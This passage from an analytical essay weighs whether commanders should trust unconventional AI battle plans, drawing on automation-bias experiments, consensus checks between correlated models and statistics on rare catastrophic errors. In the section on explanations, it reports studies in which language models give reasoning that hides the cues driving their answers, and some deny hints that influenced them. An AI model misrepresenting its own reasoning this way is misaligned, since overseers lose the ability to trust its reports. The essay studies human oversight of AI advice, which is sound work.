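That may be enough for the tank, where following the recommendations does more good than harm as long as fewer than a quarter of the plans are bad. A dozen tests without a failure would make that likely. A record of similar length that includes failures is much weaker evidence. If 18 of 20 unconventional recommendations worked, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 28 per cent, so the army still can't rule out that following them does harm on average. If a bad plan does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the failure rate has to be below about 1 per cent, and showing that takes about 300 tests without a failure. Where one recommendation in 50 is unconventional, the system would have to make about 15,000 recommendations to provide that many tests.

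The tests also have to be independent. In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 2, an experiment in which software matched weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but there were only about 20 problems. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Most of the invalid recommendations in that case evidently had a common cause, so the record is closer to 20 independent tests than to 6,000.

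In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports a more impressive figure from a later experiment, DASH 3, where 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of those made by people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the scenario was deliberately unfamiliar to the people taking part, that they worked with unclassified stand-in data, and that the winning company had carefully prepared its inputs. Even without these caveats, the 97 per cent would not be an estimate of q, because a viable plan can still be worse than the one the commander had in mind.

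### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and is right on 98 per cent of the 950 ordinary ones and 60 per cent of the 50 unconventional ones. Its overall accuracy is 96 per cent, but a commander who followed its unconventional plans would lose an average of 0.60 on each at the stakes in the river case. People and machines mostly agree on easy cases, so their disagreements tend to be about hard ones. In the knee study, the AI was right on about 80 per cent of all scans but only 56 per cent of those where the radiologist disagreed with it.

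Planning software also tends to choose plans it overrates, because it searches for the one with the highest predicted value. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars. A planner that stays close to its training data can hardly improve on the human driving it learned from. If it considers braking later or pulling out earlier than good drivers do, it may find a better plan, but its predictions for those manoeuvres are unreliable, and by picking the highest prediction it tends to select manoeuvres it overrates.

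Suppose software compares ten familiar plans and ten strange ones, each with a true 60 per cent chance of success. Its estimates are off by up to 10 percentage points for the familiar plans and up to 20 for the strange ones, with every error in that range equally likely. If it recommends the plan with the highest estimate, it will choose a strange one more than nine times in ten, and the predicted chance of success will average about 76 per cent. The strange plans are no better than the familiar ones, but the software can overestimate them by more.

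Testing the software's predictions on past data doesn't reliably expose this. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than chance. Standard methods still gave estimated gains of around 60 per cent. They also show theoretically that this can happen even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past cases, because past data contain no outcomes for decisions nobody made. This gives an army reason to distrust any evaluation in which the planning software, or a simulator built on the same assumptions, also scores the plans. In exercises, whenever the machine's plan and the commander's differ, the army could instead toss a coin to decide which one the troops carry out, then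 compare the average results.

The same effect means a commander can reasonably doubt a plan because it looks too good, even if she can't fault it in detail. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) shows mathematically that a decision-maker who believes the best achievable result is unlikely to be large can use that belief to get better performance guarantees, even if the belief is fairly loose. An officer who has never known attacks on defended towns to succeed nine times in ten can use that experience to judge a plan when the screen shows a 90 per cent chance of success.

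### When a bad plan would be a catastrophe

So far, a bad plan has lost one tank. Suppose it would instead let the enemy surround a division, a loss 100 times as large as the possible gain. Always following the machine would then lose an average of 19.2 times that gain per plan. Letting the more discerning commander veto plans easily meets the condition for improving on this, but it still loses 7.5 times the gain per plan because she misses 40 per cent of the bad ones. Refusing every such plan is better than either. Even if she didn't doubt a plan and it then passed the check, the odds of it being good would be only 24 to 1, and they would have to be better than 100 to 1 to justify following it.

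The argument reverses if the commander's own plan is the one likely to end in catastrophe. If she is about to be surrounded anyway, a good machine plan might gain three times as much as a bad one loses. With q at 0.8, her veto would then help only if she were more than 12 times as likely to doubt a bad plan as a good one.

A good average can also mask rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lowers the average result by 1 per plan, which cancels the whole gain from referral at the river, and an army would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high. Averages are also a doubtful guide here, because an army that loses its only reserve can't make up the loss over the next thousand decisions. Simpson expects military AI to be risk neutral, which means it would treat a small chance of a huge loss like a certain small loss with the same average.

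A general can guard against this when setting limits, but a cap on the probability of loss is the wrong way to do it. According to *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), an option can pass such a cap if it rarely exceeds its budget, even when the excess is large. Suppose the chance of losing any tanks must stay below 10 per cent. A plan with a 9 per cent chance of losing one tank passes, and a plan with a 5 per cent chance of losing 40 passes more comfortably. The general could instead limit the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, which is 0.9 tanks for the first plan and 20 for the second, so this rule distinguishes the plans. The software still has to estimate that 5 per cent chance from very few examples of a force losing 40 tanks at once.

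## How people respond to machine advice in experiments

Whether a commander should act on her doubts depends on how often she rejects bad advice and how often she rejects good advice. Researchers can measure both in experiments where they know which advice is good. Few have done this with soldiers. In the most detailed military experiment, participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, a much simpler task than planning a river crossing.

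### West Point cadets and aircraft identification

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to classify an aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised for five rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The first five of these showed enough to work out the answer, while the last five hid one of the three features completely. After most answers, a supposed team member offered advice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied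 whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds and the public in 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation for the difference, but cadets changed their answers much less often in both sets of figures.) Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they believed the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public responded little to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was an AI or a human.

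The cadets paid more attention to testing than to whether the adviser was a machine, which is encouraging for people who want commanders to rely on a system's record. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong about half the time, and so was the other one. With only two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so a cadet who ignored all the advice would have lost nothing on average, though the participants couldn't have known this. A commander who was equally reluctant to follow a system that was right four times in five would lose most of its benefit.

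### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could have checked the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, they estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

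The cadets also had more opportunities to be misled, because wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. If both groups were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and members of the public about one time in three.

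Skill may explain much of this difference. Many members of the public were close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The researchers adjusted for skill, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of it. The public also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. More of the cadets were men, and more had studied science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped but say they can't prove it.

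The cadets' opinions of AI are another possible explanation. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but they were less impressed by its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

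Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are probably much too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The AI was right in roughly 258 of those rounds. Cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time would already have agreed with it in about 199 of them, and so had no reason to change their answer. Most of the 229 rounds counted as aversion were therefore probably rounds in which cadets kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

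The study is fairly good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice on a simple task, but it provides little evidence of how often they reject right advice. It also didn't test whether people miss a problem because the machine fails to flag it.

The AI never gave unconventional advice, because "friendly" and "enemy" are both ordinary answers. At most, its answer differed from the participant's own. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice against the picture. The commander at the river may have only experience to check the tank recommendation against, and the recommendation contradicts that experience.

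### What makes people more willing to change their minds

The comparison group came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same test to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each country. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Sensibly, they did so more often when the aircraft was harder to identify and less often if they had done well in practice. Again, the advice merely differed from the participant's answer.

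People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine. If so, people's preference depends on what they think the alternative is, and it is misleading to describe them as generally for or against machine advice.

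In one study, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to follow its advice than people with very little or a lot. An army might worry that a short introductory course on AI would make its officers more credulous until they learned more. The study can't settle this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable substitute for military personnel here, because identifying an aircraft from three features takes no special background. But a commander has years of experience to set against the machine's advice, and experience can be a disadvantage if the advice is good. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice about numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security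 professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Here too the advice differed from the person's own estimate but was within the normal human range.

People also trust a machine more when it chooses as they would. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 people without medical training to decide which casualty to treat in imagined emergencies. Each participant then saw an AI make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, though the overall correlation between agreement and trust was weak. Participants rated the AI but did not have to decide whether to follow it. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so it may be reasonable to distrust a machine that would save a different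 patient.

The result suggests that officers may lose trust in a system that often gives unconventional advice, even if it is usually right. Nearly every competent officer would disagree with a recommendation to send a tank into a town, for example. Smith and colleagues did their work for a DARPA programme that is studying whether people will delegate more readily to an AI that decides as they do. An army could probably make its planning software more popular by tuning it to each commander's habits, but the software would then mostly propose what the commander would have done anyway.

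### Approving strikes and pulling the trigger

*Black Box Warfare*, a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested people who might use a military targeting system. The researchers built a close replica of a real one and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

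These results seem to contradict the Israeli officers who said they had barely checked Lavender's targets. Both could be accurate, because an officer who has to get through a long list of targets during a war may behave differently from someone who considers a few cases for a researcher.

The experiment also can't show whether people approve too many strikes overall, because it compared two sources of intelligence. Suppose only half of all proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 80 per cent of those based on human intelligence and 70 per cent of those based on software. They trust the software less than they trust their colleagues, but still approve far too many of the strikes it proposes. Preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the software's intelligence is at least as good. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying heavily on a single study.

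A proposal to attack a suspected military target is ordinary advice for military personnel, and the participants were asked to assess it, not to compare it with a plan of their own. Their caution about civilian casualties might carry over to the tank plan if the town were full of residents. It is less clear whether they would be as cautious about a strange plan that endangered only soldiers.

In an Australian experiment, the machine's information seemed to make little difference. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) put 54 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely operated weapon. In short films, a stranger approached the team and took out a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried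 labels like those image-recognition software would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

In the series with the camera, the trainees made the correct decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers thought the films might have been so clear that nobody needed the labels. They darkened and blurred the films and tried again with 27 new participants, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. With so few people, though, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

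The trainees did need help, since the camera had an unusual shape and many of them shot the person holding it. When that person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model estimated only a 32 per cent chance of a correct decision, even in the clearer films. Wrong labels may have done little harm in this experiment because people relied on their own eyes, in which case correct labels also did little to help.

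The labels identified an object, so they resembled unconventional advice even less than a report of whether an aircraft is friendly. A gunner can check the label "camera" by looking for a camera, but a commander told to "send the tank" can't confirm the plan by looking at the tank.

### What serving officers say about trusting AI

Most of these participants were at the start of their careers or had never served. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read descriptions of an imaginary war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated how much they would trust the technology. Nine details of the descriptions varied at random, including the technology's accuracy, its independence from human control and the number of civilian deaths.

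Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most accurate technology and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. But officers also trusted technology less when humans operated it entirely by hand than when they shared control with it. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

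The officers cared about accuracy, but they seemed to care more about consequences. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Good test results may not persuade such officers.

The officers trusted AI about equally whether allies or adversaries had also adopted it. This is some evidence against the idea that commanders will follow their systems for fear of losing to enemies who follow theirs. But it is weak, because the officers gave their ratings in a classroom, where their answers had no consequences and they faced no threat of defeat. The survey also covered weapons and sensors, not just planning tools, and did not give officers any advice to accept or reject. It therefore doesn't show how they would respond to an unconventional plan, even though they are the group most likely to receive one.

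### Advice on whole plans

Wargames are closer to a commander's work, but the published evidence is limited. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, a language model much less capable than those now available.

In a game set in the Pacific, officers on a staff course asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players took about 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the early recommendation anchored the players, who kept working from it when they should have started again. They say the team nearly lost the game as a result.

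The other exercise asked Army strategists to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended, so they were able to reject its advice. But they failed to consider Taiwan, which the AI did not mention either. Wilcox and Metcalf criticise the AI for not prompting them. This could be automation bias, with the strategists overlooking Taiwan because the AI did not mention it. However, they might have overlooked it without any AI, and there was no comparison group to show whether they would have.

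Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two games can't establish how often either problem occurs. The Pacific plan, which wasn't obviously unconventional, misled the players because it looked reasonable. Officers would question the tank recommendation more readily, but the cyberattack exercise suggests that they might spend all their time arguing about it and never notice what the software had left out.

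In the Carnegie simulation of a Taiwan crisis that Hill and Blair cite, leaders became more hesitant and slowed down to question their AI system, whereas the Pacific team deferred to its AI. This difference fits the experimental finding that people's response depends on their situation. An officer on a course who wants to finish a plan has reason to accept the first one that looks workable, while a leader about to risk a war has reason to keep questioning the AI.

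### When people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People usually did better with AI than without it, but they often did worse than the AI alone. These results contradict a common assumption among military planners that a person with good software will do better than either would alone.

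People who were better than the AI tended to do better still with its help, but when the AI was better, involving people tended to make the result worse. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. Results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

Studies of doctors fit this pattern. In Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians did harm by rejecting the AI's advice whenever the AI was more accurate than they were. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study handled poor AI advice well.

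People find it harder to improve on a better AI adviser, because their doubts about it have to be more reliable. When the AI performs worse than they do, they can keep most of their own answers and still gain from the few cases in which it detects something they missed.

This supports letting a proven system decide routine matters, such as which of several guns can reach a known target. It is less clear how it applies to the tank plan, because the experiments used ordinary tasks with answers that researchers could score, and the advice usually just differed from what the person would have said. A planning headquarters also does creative work, since its staff can build a better plan around an idea from the software. The finding about creative tasks gives some reason to let software propose unusual ideas early, while the staff can still change them, instead of presenting a finished plan for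 approval.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

One common proposal is that people should decide for themselves before they see what the machine recommends. For example, a commander would write down that she intends to send infantry before the screen showed her the machine's plan to send tanks. She would be less likely to adopt a bad plan just because it was the first one she saw.

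In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think about an AI's advice: having them give their own answer first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only if they asked. The 199 participants had to swap ingredients in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They were less likely to follow wrong advice under these measures than when they were simply shown the AI's recommendation with an explanation. But they disliked the measures that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An army could order its officers to use an unpopular procedure, but it couldn't easily stop a tired officer from writing down the first thing that came to mind.

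Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

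That is a serious drawback when the machine recommends something unconventional. A commander who has just written "infantry" has committed herself to the conventional plan, and the tank plan will look even more like a mistake. She may also be less inclined to send a patrol to check. Recording her judgement would protect her against bad advice but would also lead her to reject some good advice, so it suits a headquarters that accepts too much advice better than one that rejects too much.

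Every participant in the aircraft experiments had the safeguard of answering before receiving advice. The low rates of automation bias found there may therefore understate the risk in a headquarters where the software's plan is already on the screen when the commander arrives. The Pacific wargame suggests that delaying the advice is not enough. Because of lessons from earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the players still seized on its plan once they could ask for one. They might have spotted the shortage of resources sooner if they had been required to list their available resources first.

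Frequent practice with failures may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good record can make people worse at noticing the machine's next mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers in training to push AI systems until the systems fail, to learn what failure looks like. The idea is reasonable, but their wargames did not test it. Such training might teach officers to recognise a plan that ignores supplies, but it might also teach them to distrust everything the system proposes. An army should therefore include plans that are strange but good among the bad ones, and count how often officers accept bad plans and how often they reject good ones.

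### Letting people adjust the advice

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts seems to be a simpler remedy for algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them a statistical model that was imperfect but more accurate than they were. Many refused to use it if they had to accept its forecasts exactly. Far more chose it when they could change each forecast a little, and their predictions improved as a result. Allowing larger changes hardly made the model more appealing, which suggests that people mainly wanted some say in the outcome.

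The model's forecasts merely differed from people's own, and changing a predicted score by a few points does little harm. Adjusting a plan of attack is riskier because its parts depend on one another. A commander who is uneasy about the tank might agree to send it if infantry walk alongside, which is how armies normally protect tanks in towns. She and her staff would be more comfortable with that plan, but the tank would move at walking pace, and the software had recommended it because it could reach the far side before the enemy finished digging in. Before making the change, she should have the software estimate the result with the slower tank and compare it with sending only the infantry.

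## Whether explanations and independent checks can settle a doubt

A patrol might need half an hour to find out whether the town is empty. Within seconds, the commander can have the software explain its recommendation or have a second system assess the same situation. If either method reliably distinguished good plans from bad ones, she would get most of the benefit of a referral with almost no delay.

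### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the software's explanation for recommending a tank is that the town is nearly empty and only a tank can cross it in time. The explanation is plausible, since an officer might give the same reasons, but it is faithful only if those factors actually led to the recommendation. The real cause might be a simulator fault that lets tanks drive through rubble as fast as on a road. The commander could then check the town, find it empty, and send the tank into a street it can't get through.

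A fluent explanation may contain bad reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on problems from a graduate economics exam. When the models had to explain their answers, 86 per cent of the responses were coherent, but the reasoning was correct in only 58 per cent.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something and seeing whether the explanation accounts for the effect. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, which replaces the written reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

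*Lie to Me* reports that three newer models that reason at length before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when a hint had influenced their answers. Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

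An army could borrow one of these tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes researchers changing the factors that a model's reasoning presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes to match. If the software's explanation for the tank plan is that the town is empty, a staff officer can add 60 enemy infantry to the town and run the software again. If it still recommends the tank, the empty town wasn't the deciding factor. If the recommendation changes, the commander still doesn't know whether the town is empty, but she knows it's worth sending someone to look.

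Without a test like this, an explanation may mainly give people a feeling of understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

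The US Army's research laboratory has tested whether explanations of an AI's predictions make people's decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not make people more accurate. Those who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down.

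In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. People followed 69.9 per cent of the right advice without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. But they rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, so the explanations didn't help them catch mistakes. Explanations improved their accuracy because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

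The condition for a useful veto applies here too. With equal stakes and an AI that is right three times in four, people's rejections help only if they are more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. In every version of the experiment, they were at most about 1.6 times as likely. They were right 62 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had accepted all the advice.

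Evidence may help people more than an argument about it. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict, and they overwhelmingly found these the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. But they used the documents less when the AI also supplied a written explanation. A headquarters screen should probably show the time-stamped drone pictures of the town before any paragraph about the plan's merits.

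None of these people was an expert facing advice that contradicted her training. The commander might read the explanation more critically because the tank plan is strange, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Two gates from the artillery

*Trust in AI*, a 2022 study by Balis and O'Neill for the Royal United Services Institute in London, had already argued that making software interpretable would not be enough for commanders to trust it. Hill and Blair go further and propose doing without explanations. They would compare the outputs of several independently developed AI systems, using two automatic checks, or "gates", that run at machine speed.

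Hill and Blair call one gate calibration by consensus. If systems with different algorithms or training data reach matching recommendations, the recommendation goes to the commander, who then has some reason to trust it. They call the other gate calibration by disagreement. If the systems conflict, a human investigates, because the conflict may reveal bad data or a hidden bias. They argue that without these gates, a human on the loop will either approve everything or slow the machines down to human speed.

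Both ideas come from gunnery. By their account, an artillery mission goes ahead only when independent calculations of how to aim the guns match within a set tolerance, which catches slips such as a misread number. When gunners then adjust their fire, they expect the first shells to miss. They observe where the shells land, correct the aim and repeat until they are confident enough to "fire for effect", or attack the target in earnest.

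The comparison only partly holds. Two people calculating firing data are working on a problem with one right answer and well-understood physics. If both have the wrong location, their figures will match and the shells will hit the wrong place. The error at Minab, where the database listed a school as part of a naval base, would have passed this kind of check. Adjusting fire protects against a wrong location, but only because someone can see the real target. Comparing two planning systems that disagree shows how far apart their answers are, but not which is closer to the truth. Flying a drone over the town would be the equivalent of watching the shells land.

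### What agreement between machines is worth

Suppose two systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the town is clear of enemy infantry, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong in 1 case out of 82, or about 1.2 per cent.

Real systems tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate systems fail in exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both are wrong. When both have the same error rate p, it becomes

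p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Systems disagree | Agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

When the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second system reduces the error rate only from 10 per cent to 6. The disagreement gate also catches fewer errors, because the second system contradicts the first in only 45 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 90 per cent when their errors are independent.

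Measured correlations between language models mostly fall in the range of the table's lower rows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about as much as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

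In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from different companies were nearly as correlated as models from the same company. Adding more systems doesn't solve this either. When Chen widened the pool to 67 models, 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test still had no correct answer from any of them.

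Gorbett and colleagues found a lower figure, about 0.25, in the answers of models that anyone can download. In readings of the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families did reduce the correlation, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. Each model's accuracy mattered more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. As systems improve, the answers they agree on should become safer, mainly because each system makes fewer mistakes by itself.

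All these figures come from questions with known answers. Planning systems could differ more from one another, since one might be a language model and another search through simulated battles. But both would probably rely on the same drone pictures and target database, so hidden infantry would fool both. An army would have to measure the correlation between its own systems in exercises where the opposing side tries to deceive them.

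Staff could also use an easy check from Gorbett and colleagues that works even when nobody knows the right answer. They would ask each system, in separate questions, whether the town is clear and whether it is occupied. A system that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. The check misses any system whose answers are wrong but consistent, as they would be if infantry were hidden in the town.

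### How people react when machines agree

Agreement between machines strongly influences people, whether or not it is good evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people answer questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend, first alone and then with advice from one or more AIs that were each right 70 per cent of the time. When all three AIs on a panel were wrong, people who had been right at first kept their answer in only 21 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three disagreed with the wrong majority, they kept it in 60 to 75 per cent. Some of this deference was sensible, since a unanimous panel is more likely to be right than a divided one.

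In the used-car experiment, deferring to agreement was not sensible. Some participants saw how the AI had judged the photographs and the technical details separately. Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the two judgements matched. Seeing them match still reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Seeing them conflict made no difference. (The researchers used only eight cars of each kind on which the AI was wrong, so the exact figures are shaky.)

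The commander would therefore probably drop some sound doubts if a light on her screen showed that both systems agreed. A light showing that they disagreed might have no effect unless she had learned in training how often disagreement signals a mistake.

### Whether a strange plan could get through

Hill and Blair want their gates to help commanders use brilliant plans that no human would propose. But a planning problem can have many answers, so two good systems can easily propose different plans. Suppose the tank is the best choice and each system independently has a 30 per cent chance of proposing it. Both will propose it in only 9 cases out of 100. When one does, there is a 70 per cent chance that the other proposes something else, most likely the infantry. The disagreement then goes to the commander, who must still decide whether to trust the recommendation, now with a conflicting proposal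 that supports her doubt.

The army could build the systems to be more alike so that they agree on strange plans more often. Original ideas would then pass the consensus gate more easily, but the gate would be a less demanding test because agreement between similar systems is weaker evidence.

Hill and Blair reasonably reply that a plan can be wrong in many ways, so two truly independent systems are unlikely to arrive at the same strange plan by coincidence. Their agreement therefore means more than it would on a yes-or-no question. But current models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per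 cent of the questions, so the vote often discarded a right answer that only a minority had found. Voting could discard a brilliant plan in the same way, because such a plan is likely to begin as a minority view.

Having the second system check the tank plan for faults would make more sense than having it draw up a rival plan. A chess player can often recognize a good move that they couldn't have found themselves. Checking only for faults would let through more of the strange plans, including some bad ones whose faults neither system can detect.

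### Pfaff's objection to reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is the wrong standard for software that plans. When a program identifies a vehicle, somebody can in principle go and look. A plan is harder to check, because it may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Finding the enemy's infantry is a puzzle, but predicting how their commander will react to a tank behind them is a mystery.

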